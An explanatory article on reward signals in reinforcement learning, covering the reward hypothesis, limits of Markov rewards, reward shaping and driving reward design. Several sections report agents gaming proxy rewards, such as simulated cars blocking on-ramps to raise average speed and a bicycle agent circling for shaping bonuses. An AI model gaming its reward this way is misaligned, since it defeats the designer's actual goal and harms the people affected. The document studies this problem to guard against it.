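# Reward signals and simulated learning environments: why correctness is hard to define in reinforcement learning

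## How a reward differs from a label

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that earns higher scores. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, combined this method with several others (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2020). Engineers also use reinforcement learning to train driving software, mostly in simulation, and to improve language models at mathematics and programming.

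In supervised learning, every training example comes with the answer the system should give. A reinforcement learning system gets no such answers, so someone has to express what counts as good behaviour in another form, and much of the difficulty in defining correctness comes from having to do this.

### Learning from labelled examples

A training example in supervised learning is a pair (x, y). The input x might be an image from a car's camera. The label y is the answer attached to it, such as "pedestrian" or "brake". Barto and Dietterich's *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* gives the example of character recognition, where x is a small scanned image and y is one of the 95 printable characters.

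The system computes its own answer, h(x), and a loss function L(y, h(x)) measures how far that answer lies from the label. For categories the simplest loss is 0 for a match and 1 for a miss. For quantities it is usually the squared difference. Training then searches for the h with the lowest average loss over all N examples:

(1/N) × [L(y₁, h(x₁)) + L(y₂, h(x₂)) + … + L(y_N, h(x_N))]

The data set stays fixed during training, and the method assumes that new inputs will come from the same probability distribution as the old ones. Common inputs therefore count for more than rare ones. The labels can be wrong, since human annotators make mistakes. But the data set defines what counts as correct, and anyone can look up a single example and dispute its label.

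### The reinforcement learning loop

For some tasks nobody can supply such a data set. Barto and Dietterich mention master-level chess and the control of a national power grid, which few or no people can do well but which people can score. Millions of people can demonstrate driving, but it is hard to collect demonstrations of everything a driver might encounter. Sutton and Barto (2018) point out in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, that in interactive problems it is often impractical to collect examples that are both correct and representative of every situation the system will have to act in.

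Reinforcement learning replaces the data set with a loop between an agent, which is the system that learns, and an environment, which is everything the agent interacts with in training. Each turn of the loop has four parts:

1. The agent observes the state s. For a car this might be the map, the traffic signals, and the positions and speeds of everyone nearby.
2. Its policy π, usually a neural network, assigns a probability π(a|s) to each available action a, and the agent samples one.
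3. The environment moves to a new state s′. This step is the transition.
4. The environment returns a reward r, a number saying how good the result was.

A single function, p(s′, r | s, a), summarises parts three and four. It gives the probability of each next state and reward, given the current state and action. This works only if the state includes everything about the past that affects the future. Real observations often leave some of this information out. For example, a camera image doesn't show a child behind a parked van, even though the child is part of the world's state.

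The designer has to decide where the agent ends and the environment begins. In an exercise about driving, Sutton and Barto note that the actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques on the tyres, or decisions about where to go, and ask readers on what grounds one level is better. But the reward calculation always belongs to the environment, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

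When the environment is artificial, a program called a simulator computes what happens after each action. Barto and Dietterich point out that writing a program that produces plausible next states is often much easier than writing down all their probabilities, and that learning in a simulator can be faster, safer and cheaper than learning with a real vehicle.

One run of the loop from a starting state to an end, such as arrival, a crash or a time limit, is an episode. The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole episode, so the quantity that matters is the return:

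G₀ = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the first action, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so choosing it involves a judgement about how much they should matter. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives some figures. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead. A crash five seconds away would then carry less than 8% of its full weight, so this would be a poor setting for a car on a motorway.

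The return varies from one episode to the next, because the policy samples its actions, other road users do different things, and episodes begin in different places. A concrete starting situation, with its map, road users, signals and goal, is a scenario. If D denotes the scenario distribution, meaning how often each kind of scenario comes up, then the objective of training is

J(π) = E[G₀], with the starting state s₀ drawn from D and the actions from π.

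J(π) is the average return that policy π would earn over a very large number of episodes, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest J. The same policy can have a high J under one D and a low J under another.

Language models fit the scheme too. The state is the question plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The transition appends that token to the text. For a math problem, the reward might be 1 if the final answer passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails.

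### A score carries less information than an answer

According to Sutton and Barto, the most important feature distinguishing reinforcement learning is that its feedback *evaluates* the action taken, whereas a label *instructs* by giving the correct action. Unlike a label, which is the same whatever the learner did, a reward depends entirely on the action taken. Even a high reward doesn't show whether another action would have earned a higher one.

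Barto and Dietterich illustrate this with a person looking for mobile phone reception. The signal indicator measures the strength at the current spot, but it doesn't show which direction to walk in or whether another spot nearby is better. To find the best spot, the person has to compare readings from several places, including some worse ones. Someone looking up a name in a telephone directory, by contrast, can recognise the right entry on sight.

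Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb and the right action is to brake. The policy can brake, steer or continue, and currently gives these actions probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The network computes a raw score for each action, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. Raising one action's logit therefore raises its probability and lowers the others.

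With the label "brake", the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to braking. One training step raises the logit for braking in proportion to 1 minus braking's probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to that action's probability. If braking has probability 0.2 and the two wrong actions have probabilities 0.3 and 0.5, the logits change in proportion to (0.8, −0.3, −0.5).

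In the same example without a label, the policy samples "steer", the car swerves badly, and the reward is −1. A basic update rule in Sutton and Barto's book uses the same arithmetic, except that it replaces the labelled action with the sampled one and multiplies the result by the reward. That gives −1 × (−0.2, 0.7, −0.5), or (0.2, −0.7, 0.5). The table shows both updates with a step size of 1.

| Action | Probability before | Logit change from label "brake" | Probability after | Logit change from reward −1 for "steer" | Probability after |
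|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.20 | +0.8 | 0.46 | +0.2 | 0.20 |
| Steer | 0.30 | −0.3 | 0.23 | −0.7 | 0.12 |
| Continue | 0.50 | −0.5 | 0.31 | +0.5 | 0.68 |

After the reward of −1, the policy steers less often, which is reasonable. But nearly all the probability that steering lost has gone to "continue", so the car is now more likely to drive straight at the pedestrian. The −1 contained no information about the two actions the car did not try, so the update favoured the one the policy already preferred.

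Repetition corrects this, provided the rewards are right. Suppose braking would earn +1 and the other two actions −1 each. Weighting the three possible updates by how often the policy samples each action gives an average change of (0.32, −0.12, −0.20), which is 0.4 times the change from the label. The rewards therefore push the policy towards braking on average, but more weakly than the label does, and individual updates vary widely around that average. The factor of 0.4 is twice the probability of braking, so for a policy that brakes once in a thousand attempts it would be 0.002, and the policy would hardly learn. Sutton and Barto prove that, in general, the rule's average update follows the slope of the expected reward.

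A standard way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline, such as the average of past rewards, from each reward before updating. In the example the average reward is −0.6, so a reward of −1 is 0.4 below average and the update shrinks to (0.08, −0.28, 0.20), though "Continue" still gains the most.

The condition on the rewards matters more than the noise. If the designer had given +1 for continuing, perhaps because the car made progress and the pedestrian jumped back in time, the same procedure would have trained the car to continue. The reward is the algorithm's only information about whether braking was right.

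A better source of scores does not remove the limit either. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026), a study of tasks without automatically checkable answers, compares two uses of the same language model with the same grading criteria. As a judge, the model grades each response. It may well write a detailed critique first, but ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the grade. As a coach, the model extracts guidance on how to do better, which a teacher model converts into feedback on every token.

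Barto and Dietterich show that any supervised learning task can be turned into a reinforcement learning task, but that the reverse is generally not possible. Treating smaller losses as larger rewards is enough to convert a supervised task, though there is little point in doing so because it makes the task harder. The reverse conversion generally fails because a record of actions and their scores does not include the best action.

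### The policy produces its own data

In supervised learning, the examples exist before training starts, and the system cannot alter them. A reinforcement learning agent gets data only by acting, so a change in its policy also changes the states it visits, the actions it tries, and the rewards it learns from.

Sutton and Barto demonstrate the danger with a simple experiment. They generated 2,000 problems, each with ten actions and a single unchanging state. Each action had its own average reward, which the learner didn't know, and individual rewards varied randomly around that average. One learner always chose the action with the best average so far. After 1,000 steps it was earning about 1 per step, out of a possible 1.55, and it had found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the other two thirds, its early tries of that action had gone badly by chance, and it never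 went back. A second learner did the same, except that it chose at random 10% of the time. It usually found the best action, but because it kept making random choices, it never picked that action more than 91% of the time.

Researchers call this the conflict between exploration and exploitation. In a driving simulator, a policy that has learned to avoid merging into dense traffic will collect very little experience of merging, and so very little evidence that might change the policy. More computing time does not help if the agent keeps driving on the same quiet roads.

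However, rewards let an agent learn from its own mistakes. If the simulated car drifts onto the verge, the agent gets data about the verge and a penalty for ending up there. Imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce recorded human actions, has few such examples because competent drivers rarely drift off the road. An agent trained on rewards can also find behaviour that no teacher would have demonstrated. Barto and Dietterich cite the backgammon program TD-Gammon, whose play led human experts to change how they handled certain positions.

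### Rewards arrive late

In the pedestrian example the reward followed the action immediately, but rewards are usually delayed. A chess program makes dozens of moves before it wins or loses. A car may approach a junction too fast, brake hard three seconds later and still hit something. The penalty then arrives while the car is braking, which was the right thing to do. The problem of working out which earlier actions led to the outcome is called credit assignment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists delayed consequences among the defining features of the field, alongside uncertainty and limited information.

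One common approach is to learn a value function V(s), which estimates how much reward will follow from state s onwards. Reward measures what just happened; value is a forecast. Bista puts the confusion of the two first among the practical pitfalls for newcomers. The temporal-difference rule, which Plaat also presents, updates the forecast after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in square brackets is the gap between the old forecast and a slightly better-informed one, and α sets how far the value moves toward the new forecast. Suppose a car passes through two states, "fast approach" and then "hard braking", before a crash with reward −1. All values start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. In the first episode only "hard braking" changes, to −0.5, because it comes directly before the crash. In the second episode the car goes from "fast approach" to a state now worth −0.5,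 so the value of "fast approach" falls to −0.25. The effect of the crash spreads back one step per episode until it reaches the decision that caused it.

This is much like supervised learning with R + γV(s′) as the label. The difference, as Barto and Dietterich explain, is that the learner computes this target itself instead of getting it from a teacher. It does so using its own estimates, which may be wrong, over states that its own policy led it to visit.

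Language models have a coarse version of the same problem. A popular training method called GRPO has the model write a group of answers to one question, then compares each answer's reward with those of the rest. As *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, all the tokens of a failed answer get the same negative adjustment. If a solution has forty correct lines and one line with a sign error, the update makes all forty-one less likely. The paper's method gives the model extra information, such as error messages from failed code, so that it can find the mistake.

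*The Critical Horizon* (2026), a theoretical study of multi-step reasoning and inspection, calls the two situations outcome supervision and process supervision. Under outcome supervision, the learner sees every step and the final result, but not which steps were correct. Under process supervision, each step is also marked valid or invalid. These marks are labels, so someone or something has to decide them.

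### Games with a winner and tasks without one

Chess has all three of these difficulties. A result evaluates the play without identifying the best move, the program generates its own games, and the outcome comes at the very end. Yet nobody disputes what a chess program should achieve. Under Article 1.4 of the laws published by FIDE, the international chess federation, a player wins by attacking the opponent's king so that the opponent has no legal move. The reward follows directly from this goal, so a programmer can write it quickly and be sure that it is right. Sutton and Barto give +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end.

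Driving also has rules, and some settle specific questions, such as whether a car may pass a red light. But the rules do not determine which of two legal journeys is better. For example, one car might wait behind a cyclist for a minute while traffic builds up, and another might overtake with a legal but uncomfortably small gap.

Specialists have not settled the matter either. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) write in *Being good (at driving)* that researchers have argued over what good driving is for more than a century, and that the debate has started again for automated vehicles. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) collected experts' expectations, which included obeying traffic law as a moral baseline, driving courteously enough to earn trust, keeping traffic flowing to save fuel, and protecting vulnerable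 road users and animals. Each is sensible, but they conflict when a car is behind the cyclist, and the list includes no weights for trading one off against another.

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues propose a framework called Drivership. *Introducing Drivership* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo's own summary, bases good driving on what road users expect of one another. That is plausible, but those expectations are harder to compute than whether a chess position is checkmate. Waymo does have a numerical standard for avoiding collisions, a model of how an unimpaired driver watching the danger would respond. That model applies to emergencies and doesn't determine how long a car should wait behind a cyclist.

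Correctness is harder to judge in mathematics and programming than in chess, but easier than in driving. A numerical answer is either right or wrong, but a proof needs checking line by line, and a program can pass every test its author wrote and still fail on another input.

A training run can therefore produce a policy that has an excellent J(π) but drives badly. A high J(π) indicates good driving only under three conditions. The reward must measure good driving itself, rather than something that usually accompanies it, such as speed or the absence of crashes. The software must measure it correctly, so that a pass the simulator records as safe would also have been safe on a real street. Finally, the average must cover the right situations, not just empty roads in good weather.

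## What a single reward number can and cannot express

A reward can measure good driving only if some choice of numbers ranks policies in the same order the designer would. Such numbers exist for chess. Whether they exist for driving depends on what the designer wants and how much information the state contains.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues went further, claiming that intelligence, including abilities such as learning and perception, serves to maximise reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies to that paper and disputes its preference for a single number over methods that keep several objectives separate.

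A single reward value, such as 7, has no meaning by itself. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that rewards get their meaning from the preferences they represent, much as words get theirs from what they refer to. For instance, doubling every reward expresses the same goal because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The useful question is therefore which preferences a reward can reproduce.

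Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, answer it exactly. They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is the full record of what the agent observed and did. Distributions come in because the same policy produces a different drive each time. If A, B and C are three such distributions, a reward with a suitable discount reproduces the designer's preferences if and only if five conditions hold:

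1. Completeness: the designer prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this stays true after mixing each of them with C in the same proportion.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
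5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event t in front of both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1940s theory of expected utility. They guarantee a utility function u whose expected value ranks the distributions correctly. A designer could then reward each new event by the amount it adds to u, but that amount might depend on everything that happened earlier. The fifth condition removes this dependence and gives u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which has the same form as the return. A reward that depends only on the latest experience is called a Markov reward, and standard algorithms assume rewards of this kind.

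### Objections to the conditions

Each condition excludes some goals that people might reasonably have. Completeness is a strong demand when values are hard to compare. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the hypothesis means ruling out goals that involve incomparable values. A designer may have no view on whether a minute's delay for ten drivers is worse than passing a cyclist slightly too closely. Having no view is different from being indifferent, but the reward will rank the two outcomes anyway.

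A group's preferences can be intransitive even when each member's are transitive. Suppose three people rank waiting behind the cyclist (W), overtaking (O) and turning off onto another street (T). From best to worst, their orders are W-O-T, O-T-W and T-W-O. By two votes to one, the group prefers W to O, O to T, and T to W. A reward matching these preferences would need r(W) > r(O) > r(T) > r(W), which is impossible. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) studies this problem in reward models, which are trained on pooled human comparisons. A model that represents the options too coarsely treats different ones as identical, while a finer model can expose a cycle that no single-number reward can fit.

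Independence fails for goals with a limit on an average. Suppose a fleet operator wants the highest average speed with at most one hard brake per trip on average. Steady driving gives 40 km/h with 1 hard brake, brisk driving 50 km/h with 2, and gentle driving 30 km/h with none. The operator prefers steady to brisk driving, because brisk driving breaks the limit. Now suppose the cars drive gently on half of all trips. Steady driving on the other half brings the averages to 35 km/h and 0.5 hard brakes, while brisk driving brings them to 40 km/h and 1. The operator now prefers brisk driving, because it is faster and within the limit. No reward, including a fixed penalty per hard brake, could reproduce this reversal. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example.

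Continuity fails if no improvement in the journey can justify even a tiny probability of a crash. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that such a goal needs a reward with two parts. The agent compares policies on safety first, and considers the quality of the journey only to break ties.

Every journey carries some risk of a crash, so a car that put safety strictly first would stay parked if parking were even slightly safer. A designer who lets the car leave has accepted some rate of exchange between crashes and completed journeys. Anyone who writes a single-number reward chooses such a rate, even if they never calculate it. For example, if arriving is worth 1, staying parked 0 and crashing −1,000,000, the car should set off whenever the chance of a crash is below about one in a million.

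Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, treat several of these cases as refutations. They prove that no Markov reward can express certain multi-objective, risk-averse, and "modal" goals. Modal goals concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Bowling and colleagues would say that all such goals break one of the conditions. The two sides disagree mostly about what should count as a goal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that open-ended evolution is goal-directed in a way the hypothesis was not designed to capture.

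### When acceptable behaviour depends on an earlier choice

The fifth condition is a problem even for simple goals. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines one kind of task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies earn the highest possible return and all others earn less. A looser version requires only that every acceptable policy earn more than every unacceptable one. The paper proves that for some tasks no Markov reward can do this.

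A road with two segments is enough to show why. The car chooses the left or right lane on each segment. Keeping left throughout is acceptable and so is keeping right, but switching is not. The car passes through both segments whatever it does, and the state records only which segment it is on. Let f be the reward for the choice on the first segment and g the reward for the choice on the second, with any discount already included. The four policies earn:

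- left, left: f(L) + g(L)
- right, right: f(R) + g(R)
- left, right: f(L) + g(R)
- right, left: f(R) + g(L)

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to f(L) + f(R) + g(L) + g(R), and so do the returns of the two mixtures. If both acceptable policies beat both mixtures, their total would be larger, so no choice of f and g can work. For example, a reward of 1 for each left and 0 for each right gives "left, left" a return of 2, but "right, right" gets 0 while each mixture gets 1.

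The fifth condition allows an earlier event to weaken a preference but not to reverse it. The preference breaks this condition because left is better after left and right is better after right. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a more general reason. If two policies are both optimal under a Markov reward, so is any policy that copies one of them in some states and the other elsewhere. This also means no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

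The problem disappears if the state on the second segment includes the lane chosen on the first. The second reward can then be defined separately for four cases instead of two. If it is 1 for "left after left" and "right after right", and all other rewards are 0, both acceptable policies earn 1 and both mixtures earn 0.

Extra memory also helps with some goals about risk. Suppose an agent receives a random first reward of 0 or 1, each equally likely, and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the designer subtracts more than twice the variance from the average, the second policy scores higher, but the agent can follow it only if the state includes the first reward. Bowling and colleagues use this example to argue that a richer state can resolve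 such cases.

Adding memory increases the number of states, though. Recording one earlier lane choice doubles the states on a segment, and recording every choice over 20 segments produces about a million possible records. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an algorithm that takes a goal written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and automatically adds the required memory to the state.

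Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a small, fully specified environment or reports that none exists. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, they suggest using it to detect when a state lacks information the task needs. They tested the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets were inexpressible, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These shares are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice, because the tasks were generated at random rather than sampled from those designers want.

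Their results also show that when training uses several simulated environments, a task can be expressible in each one separately even though no single reward expresses it in all of them.

Another option is to use several reward numbers. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that they can characterise any set of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. But Bowling and colleagues note that the extra goals this allows violate at least one of the five conditions.

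### Adding guidance without changing the goal

Even when a reward expresses the goal correctly, it may arrive too late or too rarely for the agent to learn from it. A common remedy, reward shaping, adds extra reward to guide learning, but this can easily change the goal by accident. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for riding towards a target, without penalising it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

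Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a bicycle moving toward a goal. Each step earns −1, except the final move into the goal, which earns 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, so a step forward now earns +2 and a step back still earns −1. One step forward and one back earn +1 in total and return the bicycle to where it began. Three steps forward and the final move earn 106. Without discounting, 500 round trips earn 500, so the bicycle can earn more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal.

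Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potentials along the route in the bicycle example are 0, 3, 6 and 9, with γ = 1, a step forward still brings a bonus of 3, but a step back now adds a penalty of 3. A round trip earns (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as without shaping.

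The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. Discounting each bonus according to when it arrives gives the sum

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the final state has a potential of 0, the shaped return is the original return minus Φ(s₀). The agent's choices cannot affect Φ(s₀), because the starting state is fixed before it acts. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, which leaves the best policies unchanged.

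The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. In the undiscounted bicycle example, an agent whose episode ended in a crash at potential 9 would keep a bonus of 9, while one that crashed at the start would get none. Giving every final state a potential of 0 removes this difference.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of bonus guarantees that the best policies stay the same. A Brown University lecture (2024) gives the intuition for the undiscounted case, which is that the agent may gain extra reward by going round a closed loop unless the bonuses along it add up to zero.

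A good potential approximates the best policy's value function. MIT's *Recitation 4 Handout* (2022) warns that a poor one can slow learning, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. Potential-based shaping also preserves any mistakes in the original reward, so if that reward favours running red lights, the shaped version will too.

### When a stand-in for the goal can be hacked

Designers rarely have a reward that captures everything that matters, so they train the agent on a proxy, a simpler reward that stands in for the true one. This risks reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high proxy reward without doing what the designer wanted.

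Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) < J_true(π′).

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy can never make the true result worse.

One of the paper's examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot's plan involves no randomness. This proxy leaves out only one room, so a plan that scores higher on it is never worse for the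 owner.

This guarantee fails when policies can act randomly. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and does nothing otherwise, while another always cleans the kitchen. The first earns an average of 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. The second earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

Stochastic policies choose actions at random with set probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such policies in any environment, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

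To see why, suppose the two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. They must then share a best policy and a worst policy. We can mix these two policies by tossing a biased coin before each episode to decide which one to run. As the chance of running the best policy rises from 0% to 100%, the expected return under each reward rises steadily from its minimum to its maximum, so every other policy has the same expected return as some mixture. Suppose a policy π matches the 70% mixture on the proxy but the 40% mixture on the true reward. Then π scores higher than the 55% mixture on the proxy and lower on the true reward, so the pair is hackable, contradicting the assumption. The two percentages must therefore agree for every policy, which means both rewards rank all policies identically.

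This argument needs a policy that remembers the coin toss. The proof for policies without memory uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

F(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. If small changes to a policy can shift these visit counts in every direction, and no shift raises one weighted sum of the counts while lowering another, the two sums must rank all policies the same way. This remains true when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because small changes in every direction are still possible. The theorem also applies to a network that gives each action some probability, like the one in the pedestrian example.

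Unhackable proxies that rank policies differently from the true reward exist for finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in the original version of that result. The corrected condition is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. The paper also proves a similar impossibility for agents that exploit errors in a model of their environment, but finds no exception for finite sets in that case.

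However, a hackable proxy may never cause harm. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", since it counts any wrongly ordered pair of policies, including ones that training would never reach. The definition also does not account for the size of the error. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that one cannot tell from a proxy's hackability whether the trained policy will be good, bad or catastrophic.

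### Proxies that work until the agent optimises them

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that designers imagine typical behaviour and choose a proxy that tracks the goal under it. The paper represents typical behaviour by a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A measure qualifies as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

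In their traffic example, a few automated cars help regulate a stream of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under normal driving. But the trained cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway moved freely, which raised the average speed, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The correlation broke down because human drivers almost never stop on a ramp for good, so the base policy included no such cases.

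Unlike Skalse and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues allow a proxy to be badly wrong in situations the base policy never reaches. They also compare against one useful baseline instead of searching for any wrongly ordered pair. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore describes their definition as the less strict of the two.

The new definition also suggests a remedy, which is to penalise the agent for straying from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

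true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. χ² measures how far the agent's visit counts have moved from those of the base policy. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 2, the true reward must improve by at least 0.19. If χ² rises to 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so improvement is no longer guaranteed.

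The table shows median true rewards, in thousands, from two of their five test environments. In the second environment, a policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin.

| Policy | Traffic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with χ² penalty on changes in action probabilities | −1.29 | −74.8 |
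| Proxy, with χ² penalty on changes in visit counts | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

Penalising changes in action probabilities failed for insulin because slightly smaller doses, repeated many times, took patients far outside the healthy range. The penalty on visit counts depends on where the patients end up. These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties work, because each penalised row shows whichever of several penalty strengths scored best on the true reward.

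*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the idea by training against a set of plausible proxies that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward. Another option is to stop optimising the proxy early. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation of the proxy gets stronger. If it rises at first, it either keeps rising or reaches a single peak and then falls.

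Finding that peak, or calculating r, requires an independent measure of the true reward. In the traffic and insulin experiments, the researchers had written this measure themselves. A designer training a real car has no such measure and can only compare the proxy with people's judgements of how the car drove.

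## Writing a reward function for driving

Engineers usually build a driving reward in four steps. They list the outcomes that matter, choose a way to measure each one, give each measurement a weight, and add up the results. A simple version looks like this:

reward = w₁ × progress − w₂ × collision − w₃ × discomfort − w₄ × rule-breaking

The simulator evaluates the formula after every time step, often ten times per simulated second. The formula is easy to program, but none of the four steps has an agreed answer.

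### Listing and measuring the outcomes

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list outcomes that might matter: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. The last item covers pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers and pollution. Leaving an outcome out amounts to giving it a weight of zero, so if the formula has no term for comfort, a smooth ride and a jerky one earn the same reward. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found nine papers whose rewards ignored comfort, and they write that designers consistently overlook fuel and running costs.

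Even collisions are hard to score. The simplest method is a fixed penalty, but it treats a car that touches a bollard at walking pace the same as one that hits a pedestrian at speed. Some designers multiply the penalty by v² + 0.5, where v is the car's speed in metres per second, so the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is 67 times the penalty at 1 m/s. Neither method distinguishes a near miss from a wide margin. Other designers therefore add a penalty when the time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to collide if both kept their current speed and direction, falls below a threshold that the designers have to choose.

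An obvious way to measure progress is the share of the route that the car covers in each step, which adds up to 1 over a completed trip. Knox and colleagues show the problem with this measure by comparing two taxi services. One always drops its passengers exactly halfway, while the other completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average 0.5, but the researchers would much rather use the second. Many designers reward speed instead, but a car can earn that reward while driving away from its destination.

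There is an industry standard for comfort, but according to Abouelazm and colleagues it concerns vibrations that reach the passenger's spine, and it depends on the passenger's age and height and on the length of exposure. Reward designers mostly penalise strong acceleration, sudden changes in acceleration, or sharp steering. A penalty on hard braking can conflict with safety. Such measures also miss some kinds of discomfort. Knox and colleagues describe a passenger who is frightened because the driver brakes later than expected, even though the driver had seen the hazard all along. A survey could detect this fear, but it would be biased and would annoy people if it followed every trip.

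Traffic law is hard to turn into a reward function, even though it specifies penalties a designer could copy. Those penalties include fines, time in court and sometimes prison, which have no common unit, and the rules differ from region to region. Drivers also sometimes have to break one rule to respect another, and Abouelazm and colleagues found no reward function with a mechanism for relaxing a rule in such cases.

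### Choosing the weights

The weights set how much of one outcome the car should accept in exchange for another, and some published rewards set strange trade-offs. One planner from 2020 that Knox and colleagues examined subtracted 50 points for either a collision or running out of time, and 10 for running a red light. A reward from 2019 subtracted 10 points for a collision and 0.1 for every tenth of a second that passed. Ten seconds of waiting therefore lost as many points as a crash, so a car stuck behind an obstacle could score higher by driving into it.

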